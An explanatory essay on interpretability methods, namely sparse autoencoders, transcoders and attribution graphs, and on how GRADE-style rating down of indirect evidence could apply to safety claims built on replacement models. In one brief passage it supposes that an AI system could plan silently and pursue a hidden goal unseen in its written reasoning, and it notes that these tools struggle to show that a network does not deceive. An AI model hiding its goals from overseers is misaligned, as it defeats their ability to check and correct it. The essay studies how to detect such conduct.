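# Rating down interpretability evidence gathered on replacement models

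## Approximating models and the findings drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. In much recent work, they train a second model to imitate part of the network in a more readable form, study this approximating model, and then report what they find as a fact about the deployed network, the one people use. These findings could serve as evidence that a deployed network is safe, but how much they should count as such evidence is an open question. Medical reviewers who use the GRADE system handle a similar difficulty by lowering their certainty in a body of evidence when the studies behind it examined something other than the question at hand.

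### Inside a transformer

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, which is just a list of numbers. At each layer, the components read the current vector at a position, compute something from it and add the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum:

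$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and the two terms in the bracket are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$ added to the stream.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then brings over a weighted mix of the information at those positions. The full set of weights is called the attention pattern. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The classic nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the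 rest unchanged.

After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Before a component reads the stream, the network rescales the vector by a measure of its size, a step called normalisation.

Reading such a network neuron by neuron, by collecting the texts that make each one fire, mostly works poorly. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that neurons are seldom at zero and often fire for several unrelated reasons, which researchers call polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, with the concepts overlapping. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has established for large language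 models. They note that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept, and that dictionary-learning methods like the ones below can find readable units even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the network's activations at one point, say the residual stream after layer 10, and rewrites them as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. An encoder first turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero. A decoder then turns $z$ back into an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original:

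$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction which that feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts the matrices, over a large body of text, to make this quantity small:

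$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the sum of all the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first, so an SAE's inaccuracy is partly a design choice. A smaller $\lambda$ would give a closer reconstruction, but it would use more features at a time and be harder for a human reader to understand. Later designs replace the penalty with a stricter rule, such as keeping only the $k$ largest activations, but they still trade accuracy against the number of active features.

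Features come without labels, so a researcher (or, increasingly, another language model) looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common. This adds a second approximation on top of the first, and mistakes are easy to make. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check their labels unusually well for features involved in two-digit addition, because they could run every possible sum. From example texts alone, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded when the two numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. They ask how much worse the problem must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features", where nobody can run every case.

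The word "feature" can mislead because researchers use it in two senses. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure in the network's own activation space. In most experimental work, and in everything that follows, a feature is a unit of the approximating model. Such a unit may correspond to something in the network, but that correspondence has to be argued for. One reason for caution is that, according to the survey, training the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points often yields dictionaries that share fewer than half of their features. Frequent, semantically clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a good deal.

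### Transcoders: from representation to computation

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network but not how the network gets from that point to the next, which is a serious limitation for questions about mechanism. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. Suppose an SAE feature before an MLP responds to Polish surnames, and an experiment on one input shows that it drives a feature after the MLP. The experiment doesn't show whether an English surname would have had the same effect, or whether there are inputs where the Polish feature fires and the later one doesn't. This is because the path between the two features runs through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection changes with the input.

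Their remedy is the transcoder, which others had proposed earlier without exploring it. It has the same two-step form as an SAE, but its input $x$ is what goes into an MLP layer and its target is what comes out:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{Loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

On paper the change is tiny. The SAE's loss compares the reconstruction with the SAE's own input, and the transcoder's loss compares it with the MLP's output. But the SAE models a representation, whereas the transcoder models a computation, and can take the MLP's place. The nonlinear step in the middle of the MLP disappears from view, and the direct link between a feature in an early layer and one in a later layer (at the same token position) becomes a simple product:

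$$\text{contribution} = \underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that the earlier feature writes and $e_j$ the direction that the later feature reads. The second factor comes from the trained weights alone. A researcher can therefore say something general about how Polish surnames feed into the later feature, without going through inputs one at a time.

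An SAE annotates the network's own computation, but a transcoder proposes a new one, and its loss function does not measure whether this resembles how the MLP gets from input to output. It is also unclear how much transcoder features differ from neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many of them as "neurons in disguise".

### Cross-layer transcoders

The transcoder above is a per-layer one: each feature writes to the output of its own layer. Networks often repeat and amplify the same signal over many layers, and per-layer transcoders then give one near-identical feature for every repetition. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues avoids this by letting a feature write to its own layer and to all later ones. It has two equations. The first computes the feature activations at layer $\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$:

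$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell \, x^\ell\right)$$

JumpReLU passes a number through if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The second equation reconstructs the output of the MLP at layer $\ell$, written $y^\ell$, from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

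So the reconstruction at layer 3 adds up what the features of layers 1, 2 and 3 each write to layer 3. Training covers all $L$ layers at once and minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\| \, a_i^\ell\right)$$

The reconstruction loss is the squared error summed over layers. In the sparsity loss, $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ concatenates the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and $c$ is a constant. Because tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, a feature that is clearly on adds about the same penalty whether it fires strongly or very strongly. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features.

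CLTs take a lot of compute to train. A network with $L$ layers needs $L$ encoders but $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, so a 40-layer network needs 820 decoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time. They estimated that training a CLT for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on a single H100 chip. These compute requirements limit which networks outsiders can study with CLTs. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* (2025), by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, lists CLTs for three open models, the largest being GPT-OSS 20B, and per-layer transcoders for others up to Gemma 3 27B.

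### Reconstruction error

No approximating model reproduces its target perfectly. The reconstruction error is the difference between the network's real activations and the approximating model's version of them. Suppose an MLP's true output at one position is the vector (3, 4), and the transcoder's reconstruction is (3, 3). The error is the vector (0, 1), with a squared length of 1. The true output has a squared length of 9 + 16 = 25, so the squared error is 1/25, or 4%, of the true output's squared length.

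The same error gives a different percentage when it is normalised differently. Using lengths instead of squared lengths, the error is 1 against 5, or 20%. Many papers, including *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report the fraction of variance unexplained. Variance in the ordinary statistical sense measures distance from the average, so if this layer's average output were (3, 2), the true output would lie at a squared distance of 4 from it, and the same error would be 25%. Dunefsky and colleagues instead put the transcoder into the network and record how much worse the network gets at predicting text. Percentages from different papers can't be compared without knowing what each was divided by.

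### Replacement models

Once every MLP layer has a transcoder, researchers can build a replacement model. They run the network as usual, including attention, but at each layer they add the transcoders' reconstruction to the residual stream instead of the MLP's output. From the second layer on, the transcoders' input already contains their own errors. They were not trained on such input, and the errors can compound. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original for only half of the prompts.

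That is too loose a fit for studying what the original did on a particular prompt. For this purpose they build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. Hanna and Ameisen set out the procedure, which comes to the following:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
2. Swap in the transcoders. At each layer and token position, add the recorded reconstruction error back in as a constant. In the example above, the transcoder supplies (3, 3), the constant supplies (0, 1), and the total is the true (3, 4).
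3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values, so that they no longer respond to anything.

The result matches the original network's activations and output exactly. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a worthless transcoder that always returned (0, 0) would give an exact match, because the constant would supply (3, 4). Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

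Freezing attention and normalisation and removing the MLPs leaves only one nonlinear step, each feature's activation threshold. The input to any feature is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier parts of the model, which can be listed one by one. Because attention is fixed, however, researchers can use the model to see that information moved from one word to another, but not why the network moved it.

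### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is that list of contributions, drawn as a network of nodes and arrows for one prompt and one output token. Some nodes stand for the input tokens, some for the features active at each position, and some for the candidate output tokens. The remaining ones are error nodes, which stand for the constants added back in step 2. An arrow from source $s$ to target $t$ has the weight

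$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times the strength of the connection. A feature with activation 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1 to its target. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in. They influence the rest of the graph, and nothing in the graph accounts for them. As *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) puts the contrast, one can inspect a path through feature nodes feature by feature, while error nodes are opaque.

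Raw graphs are far too big to read, and even those for short prompts can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes that have little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold but reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes". The diagrams in published papers are the result of this process, so they show less than the full graph.

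Hanna and Ameisen provide a good example of such a finding. They gave Qwen-3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, the text "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for the continuation "an accountant". To get "an" right, the model must represent "accountant" in some form before writing it. In the attribution graph, features for "accountant" are already active at the word "is", and they feed other features that promote "an". The natural interpretation is that the model selects the noun first and then the article to match. Experiments on the original network support this interpretation, since switching the features off lowered the probability of "an" and switching them on raised it. On a harder task, completing rhyming couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the models plan a whole line in advance.

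### The finding and the claim

Results like these bear on safety because an AI system that plans silently could pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in its written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen draw this connection themselves and report seeing little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models. Such a result could appear in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case starts from a claim about the system, splits it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. One of the smaller claims might be that the network does not plan several steps ahead in the situations where it will be used, with a set of attribution graphs as the evidence.

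The graphs contain features whose labels are guesses based on examples. These features belong to transcoders, which reproduce the MLPs with some error and do not reproduce the attention patterns. If the network had planning machinery that the transcoders failed to learn, it would appear in the graph as influence from unlabelled error nodes. Each graph also describes a local replacement model that matches the network exactly on only one prompt.

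The people who build these tools already know this. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that discover circuits (the interacting parts behind a behaviour) within the target model from those that first construct a replacement model and discover circuits in that. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, an independent reproduction on the small model GPT-2, describes CLTs as "an indirect approach to circuit analysis". Ameisen and colleagues also call their approach "indirect", because "our replacement model may use different mechanisms from the underlying model". They follow up with perturbation tests in the underlying model, because the graph by itself is a finding about the approximating model, while a safety case concerns the deployed network.

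## How GRADE rates down indirect evidence

Medical reviewers often meet the same difficulty. They may want to know whether a drug prevents fractures in elderly women when the only trials measured bone density in younger ones. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system for rating the certainty of such evidence and recording the reasons. A working group of clinicians, methodologists and public health officials has developed it since 2000. Cochrane, the network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted it, as Schünemann and Higgins note in the Cochrane handbook.

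### Levels and starting points

A GRADE rating covers all the evidence on one outcome taken together, rather than a single study. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in the *GRADE Handbook*, define four levels:

- **High:** reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** the true effect is probably close to the estimate, but it could be substantially different.
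- **Low:** the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.
- **Very low:** the true effect is probably substantially different.

A rating only makes sense for a specific claim, because reviewers may rate down the same data for one claim and not for another. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trials in which corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of plausible true values) from 6 to 52. If the claim is that the drugs prevent some deaths, reviewers don't rate down, because the whole interval is above zero. But for the claim that they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, reviewers rate down because part of the interval is below 10.

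GRADE starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that observational studies start lower because people who take a treatment tend to differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of those differences. One exception is a study of 97,000 colonoscopy patients with no control group. It gives high-certainty evidence of how often colonoscopy causes bowel perforation, because perforation within any given 30 days is very rare in people who haven't just had the procedure.

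Reviewers can lower the rating one or two levels from its starting level for each of five reasons. Four are flaws in the design or conduct of the studies (risk of bias), unexplained disagreement between studies (inconsistency), too few patients or events (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished (publication bias). The fifth is indirectness. Reviewers can also rate observational evidence up, for instance when an effect is very large or grows with the dose. The deductions add up, so evidence from randomised trials that loses one level for imprecision and one for indirectness ends at low certainty. Guideline panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate (Guyatt 2025, *Core GRADE 7*).

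### The target question and the test

Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues set out Core GRADE, a pared-down version of the system, in seven *BMJ* articles in 2025. The fifth, *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), defines indirectness as a mismatch between the question that reviewers want to answer and the best evidence they have. To find mismatches, reviewers split the question into its population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), then compare this target PICO with the PICO of the studies.

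GRADE assesses a study as it was carried out, even if that differed from the plan. In one trial, 901 adults at a smoking cessation service received either nortriptyline or a placebo on top of nicotine replacement. After a year, 11% of the nortriptyline group had stopped smoking, against 9% of the placebo group. But four weeks after the quit date, only 59% of the nortriptyline group were still taking the drug. The trial is therefore indirect evidence about what would happen if a smoker took nortriptyline as directed, and Guyatt and colleagues would rate it down for that question. The same trial could be direct evidence for a health service that wants to know what would happen if it offered the drug to typical patients. How indirect a study is thus depends on the question it is used to answer.

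A mismatch between the studies and the target lowers the rating only if reviewers judge that the size of the effect is likely enough to differ substantially between them. If they have no reason to think that a drug works differently in women, they can apply trials in men to women without rating down. Where the studies include both men and women, reviewers can compare the two groups, and GRADE treats any difference as inconsistency. Indirectness arises when almost all the data come from one group. Reviewers then have to reason from mechanism or from analogous conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure".

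### Different patients

Guyatt and colleagues expect reviewers to rate down less often for population than for any of the other three elements. A treatment that cuts a risk by a third in one group usually cuts it by about a third in another, even if the two groups have very different starting risks.

Indirect evidence can give more certainty than direct evidence. One review team asked whether dialysis patients who need a new heart valve bleed more with a mechanical valve, which requires long-term anticoagulants, than with a biological one, which doesn't. The studies of dialysis patients gave only very low certainty, so the team pooled five randomised trials comparing the anticoagulant warfarin with a placebo in other kinds of patients. Bleeding was about three times as frequent on warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). The team rated this evidence down for the different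 population and still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

Sound evidence can become indirect when the target changes, as happened with two antibody treatments for covid-19. Randomised trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then emerged with changes to the spike protein, where the antibodies bind. Nobody had run a trial in patients with omicron, but laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The guideline panel concluded that the original trials were now only very indirect evidence, and it strongly recommended against the drugs. The panel could tell that the change in the virus mattered because it knew how the antibodies worked.

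The *GRADE Handbook* gives avian influenza as a similar case. Good trials show that antiviral drugs work against seasonal influenza, but a panel judged that the avian virus might respond far less to them, so it rated the evidence down two levels.

How far reviewers rate down also depends on what they want to infer. When doctors try an established drug on a new disease, its benefits may not carry over, but its side effects probably will. Guyatt and colleagues therefore suggest rating down evidence of harms by one level or not at all.

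### Different treatments and comparisons

Differences in interventions fall in the middle of Guyatt and colleagues' ranking. Doses differ, patients stop taking their pills, and devices improve. Continuous glucose monitors, for example, have changed so much since the late 1990s that diabetes guideline writers must repeatedly choose whether to discard studies of obsolete devices or include them at a lower certainty.

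More direct evidence can have other problems. A trial of bowel cancer screening in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited some of its 84,000 participants to have a colonoscopy. The invitation reduced the risk of cancer by 18%, but many of those invited did not attend. A second analysis, limited to Norway, estimated a 45% reduction for those who attend. This second figure is closer to what a patient wants to know, but it has a higher risk of bias.

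Comparisons are a more common reason for rating down, especially in trials of new drugs. Manufacturers have tested new antipsychotics against excessive doses of an older one, which made the new drugs look less toxic. Of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, seven began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown that a different treatment was better.

Reviewers don't need to rate down for some mismatches because they know which way the mismatch biases the result. Trials in kidney cancer compared sunitinib with an older drug, interferon-alfa, and let patients switch to sunitinib if the older drug failed. Many patients in the interferon-alfa group may therefore have taken both drugs, which is a mismatch for anyone who wants to compare each drug on its own. But the switching could only have narrowed the gap between the groups. Sunitinib and related drugs came out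 ahead anyway (relative survival 1.3, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5), so Guyatt and colleagues see no need to rate down the conclusion that these drugs are superior. If the two groups had done equally well, the switching would have been a serious flaw, because reviewers couldn't have told whether interferon-alfa was just as good or whether the later sunitinib had made up the difference.

### Surrogate outcomes

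A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, such as blood pressure for strokes or bone density for fractures. Guyatt and colleagues consider evidence based on surrogate outcomes highly likely to be rated down.

The main example concerns mitral stenosis, the narrowing of a heart valve. Doctors can widen the valve through a catheter or by open surgery, and patients want to know which better prevents heart failure symptoms in the long run. None of the trials in the relevant review measured this outcome. Six trials with 458 patients measured a surrogate, the area of the valve opening after 30 months, and found a difference of 0.13 cm² (95% confidence interval from 0.09 lower to 0.35 higher). The reviewers inferred, with very low certainty, that there was little or no difference in symptoms. They took off one level each for the surrogate, imprecision and inconsistency.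 Rating down for the surrogate alone would have left the certainty of the evidence at moderate.

GRADE sometimes rates evidence down two levels because it relies on a surrogate outcome. In advanced kidney disease, disturbed calcium and phosphate metabolism can lead to fractures and heart attacks. Trials that measured only calcium and phosphate are rated down two levels as evidence about fractures, while trials that measured bone density may be rated down only one. Schünemann and colleagues explain the difference by causal distance, meaning the number of steps between the surrogate and the outcome. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, a help page for guideline writers, gives the steps for blood vessels. Lowering the calcium-phosphate load is supposed to reduce calcification of the vessels, which is supposed to reduce heart attacks and strokes, but either step could fail.

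Surrogates are suspect because treatments that improved one have often had disappointing results in trials that measured the real outcome. This can happen even when the surrogate predicts the outcome well among untreated patients. People with denser bones may have fewer fractures, but a drug that raises bone density may not prevent fractures, because it could raise density without making bone stronger, or it could cause falls.

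### Levels or numbers

Since reviewers can measure how well a surrogate tracks an outcome, they could in principle calculate how far to rate down the evidence. Guyatt and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can make explicit numerical assumptions and model the likely results, but they leave this modelling out of Core GRADE because they expect only a "marginal" gain in rigour.

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments, took a more numerical approach. Its *Validity of surrogate endpoints in oncology* (2011) uses trials that measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. Reviewers calculate the correlation, across trials, between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. If the validation study is highly reliable, a correlation of at least 0.85 (measured at the lower end of its confidence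 interval) proves the surrogate valid, and one of 0.7 or less proves it invalid. Between those values, its validity is unclear.

For the unclear cases IQWiG uses the surrogate threshold effect. Reviewers fit a line through the trials:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial $i$, $\beta_i$ is its effect on the outcome, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of $\beta_i$ that the line does not explain. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the whole uncertainty interval around the predicted effect on the outcome lies above zero. A poor surrogate has a wide interval and therefore a high threshold, but a large enough effect on the surrogate can still exceed it.

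Suppose the threshold is a 28% slowing of tumour growth, and a new drug slows growth by 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 55%. The lower end is below 28%, so the drug fails the stricter test. Its 80% interval runs from about 30% to 50% and passes, which earns a weaker conclusion. IQWiG has three grades of conclusion, called proof, indication and hint, and the best one available depends on the reliability of the validation studies as well:

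| Reliability of validation studies | High correlation | Medium correlation, 95% interval above threshold | Medium correlation, only 80% interval above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Proof | Proof | Indication |
| Limited | Indication | Indication | Hint |
| Moderate | Hint | Hint | None |

The numbers are therefore still reduced to a few grades, and someone has to judge reliability before using them. IQWiG also warns that no threshold is generally accepted, that correlation alone doesn't validate a surrogate, and that a surrogate valid for one disease or type of treatment may not be valid for another. It reviewed 15 publications on colon cancer and six on breast cancer and judged their reliability low overall. Two studies of early colon cancer found a high correlation between disease-free survival and overall survival, but IQWiG did not count this as proof because both studies were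 unreliable.

Strict thresholds can also reject good surrogates. In *Evaluation of surrogate validation approaches accepted in German health technology assessment*, Buch and Schönstein (2025) simulated trials in which the true correlation was 0.85. With five trials of 1,000 patients each, and a treatment that cut both progression and death rates by 30%, the threshold method produced proof only about 40% of the time. Buch and Schönstein work for Boehringer Ingelheim, a drug company that would benefit from looser standards, but their statistical point is sound. A numerical discount requires many cases in which researchers have measured both the surrogate and the real outcome. Where there are few such cases, Guyatt and colleagues are probably right that the extra arithmetic adds little.

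### Evidence from models and animals

Some medical evidence comes from computer models, such as simulations of how a screening programme would affect cancer deaths. After consulting experts and holding a workshop with modellers, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues (2021) concluded in *GRADE Guidelines 30* that the usual reasons for rating down, including indirectness, also apply to evidence from models. Detailed instructions for each reason were still in preparation.

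Reviewers have had to work out the details themselves. In *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, they started from the lowest certainty among the bodies of evidence for the model's main inputs, so a model built on low-certainty data could not start at high certainty. They then judged the model's credibility and its relevance to the question. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* follows a similar procedure for estimates of how many people have back pain, neck pain and knee osteoarthritis. It considers the model's structure and calibration as well as its inputs, and notes that GRADE had no specific guidance for modelled prevalence.

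Schünemann and colleagues would rate animal studies down further, generally by two levels, so even excellent experiments on rats or monkeys would end up as low-certainty evidence. But they treat evidence of harm differently from evidence of benefit. Although animal tests don't reliably predict which substances will poison people, signs of toxicity in animals should still make a panel cautious.

GRADE does not always rate down laboratory evidence in the same way. Tests may show that the bacteria in an area have become resistant to the antibiotic methicillin. Schünemann and colleagues accept this as potentially high-quality evidence for treating suspected infections there with a different antibiotic. The laboratory has tested the same organism that the drug must kill, and the inference from laboratory results to patients is short and well understood.

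### Disagreement between raters

The usual complaint about GRADE is that its levels are coarse and that different people assign different ones, and its developers concede much of this. Schünemann and colleagues describe evidence with three borderline weaknesses, which one reviewer could reasonably leave at high and another could rate down to moderate. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues admit that users have found it hard to decide whether to rate down by one level or two. In *Core GRADE 4*, they report low agreement between users of a leading tool for judging bias in trials, and they cite three reviews that counted a study as high-risk after one, two and three serious flaws respectively.

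Raters can also choose the final level first and find the reasons afterwards. On Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* Q&A page, one user felt that some evidence deserved a very low rating, and the reply lists several combinations of deductions that would produce that rating.

In reply, Schünemann and colleagues cite research in which trained raters reached reliable judgements, but their main argument is that GRADE's "great merit" is forcing reviewers to make their judgements explicit, even if it does not make them reproducible. Certainty is a continuum, and they accept that any division of it is partly arbitrary in exchange for ratings that are simple and easy to check. This is a good answer when readers can see the reasons and revise the rating themselves, but a weaker one when a decision depends directly on the level, since a system could then pass or fail depending on who rated the evidence.

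### From patients to networks

GRADE's four elements have rough counterparts in a claim about a neural network:

| Element | In a drug trial | In a claim about a network | A possible mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients with a certain condition | The deployed network, on the inputs it will meet in use | A replacement model, a smaller network, or short test prompts |
| Intervention | The drug | A perturbation, such as switching a feature off | A change much larger than any that occurs in normal use |
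| Comparison | A placebo | The same run without the perturbation | A baseline run with attention frozen |
| Outcome | Symptoms or death | The behaviour that matters | The probability of a single token |

In their experiment on "an accountant", Hanna and Ameisen switched features off in the original network. The result is direct evidence, in both population and outcome, about how that network chooses between "a" and "an". It is indirect in both as evidence about whether the same network plans ahead during a long task, because the inputs and the behaviour would be quite different.

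Applying GRADE to interpretability is only an analogy. GRADE's developers wrote it for health care, and their expectations about which mismatches matter come from long experience with patients. Interpretability has a much shorter record of findings later checked against the deployed network. Many safety claims also do not involve an intervention. For example, "the network does not plan several steps ahead" describes what the network does when left alone, so it is more like a claim about how common a disease is than a claim about a treatment. GRADE offers little guidance on such claims.

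The analogy is weakest for the replacement model itself, which could count as a different population or as a surrogate outcome. A replacement model resembles an animal model in that researchers experiment on it and apply the result to the system they care about. GRADE would usually rate such evidence down two levels. But rats resemble humans because they share ancestors, and much of their biology works in the same way, whereas a transcoder resembles an MLP because it was trained to match the MLP's outputs, which is little evidence that the intermediate steps match. However, researchers can measure how far a transcoder departs from its target on any input, which they can't do for a rat and a person.

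A sparse autoencoder fits better as a surrogate outcome. The deployed network does the computing, just as real patients had their valves measured, and the feature's activation stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether the network is using a concept. Medical experience with surrogates suggests requiring evidence that changing the feature changes the behaviour, as well as evidence that the feature is active whenever the concept is present.

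Attribution graphs resemble both evidence from a different population and evidence from a surrogate outcome. They describe a separate model, but one that contains the original network's attention patterns and recorded errors. A rater who took off levels for both could easily penalize one weakness twice. Guyatt and colleagues warn in *Core GRADE 4* about this kind of double counting, which happens when tools for assessing bias include items that belong under indirectness. It seems better to choose whichever description fits the finding and then apply GRADE's basic test by judging how likely the deployed network is to behave substantially differently.

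The direction of the error matters here, as it did for sunitinib. If a replacement model errs mostly by leaving things out, the omissions are a bigger problem for a finding that the network doesn't plan than for a finding that it does.

Direct evidence is also usually easier to get for networks than for patients. Doctors often rely on animal studies and surrogate outcomes because a direct trial would be dangerous or take decades, but anyone who has a network's weights can usually repeat a perturbation in the network itself with modest effort. Under GRADE, reviewers accept indirect evidence mainly when good direct evidence is missing, and that justification often won't apply to networks.

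## The main views on how far to discount

Interpretability researchers rarely speak of rating evidence down, but many have said what they would want to see before trusting a finding from an approximating model. Their views fall roughly into five positions, though some researchers hold parts of more than one. None of these researchers uses GRADE's levels, so any figure such as "one level" or "two levels" is inferred from their recommendations.

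### Attribution graphs as hypotheses

The people who build replacement models treat an attribution graph only as a hypothesis. In perturbation tests, Ameisen and colleagues pushed the original network's activations in the direction of one feature and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results mostly agreed with the graphs.

Even sceptics regard this kind of test as the best standard available. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas became active before the network answered "Austin". The researchers then replaced that feature with a California feature in the network itself, and the network answered "Sacramento".

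The test is persuasive because it checked the transcoder's prediction on the original network. If the transcoder had misdescribed the computation, the effect would probably not have appeared. On this view, a better transcoder produces more correct hypotheses, but its quality matters much less once a hypothesis has passed a test. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish how someone arrives at a hypothesis from what justifies believing it.

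Under GRADE, an untested graph would be very low-certainty evidence about the deployed network. If its main steps passed perturbation tests, the graph would lose at most one level of certainty, and perhaps none, as evidence for claims about those steps on the prompt it traces.

However, the tests only cover what the graph contains. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues give their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes to form the acronym NDAG. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which their method doesn't explain. Perturbing the features in a graph won't reveal a mechanism missing from it, so this approach is little help in showing that a network does *not* plan or deceive.

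### A discount in steps

A rater could take off one level or two for an approximating model, as GRADE does for surrogates, according to how closely the model fits the network and which checks the finding has passed. Barez and colleagues come nearest to this position, although they propose no discount. They complain that researchers use incompatible metrics, pick favourable examples and leave out simple baselines, and that the field consequently rewards explanations for being persuasive rather than faithful. They want researchers to report on five dimensions for every method:

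| Dimension | Question | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a component's scores match its real causal effect? | Correlate the scores with the effects of switching the component off |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Replace activations with their reconstructions and see how much performance remains |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Retrain from other random seeds, or paraphrase the prompts |
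| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Switch them off, then switch off everything else instead |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Compare people's predictions with and without it |

Causal validity, for example, can be measured by a circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a network scores 80 on some task, and 20 when researchers switch off the circuit they think is responsible. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If the network scores 60 with only the circuit running, the circuit's sufficiency is 60/80, also 0.75. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

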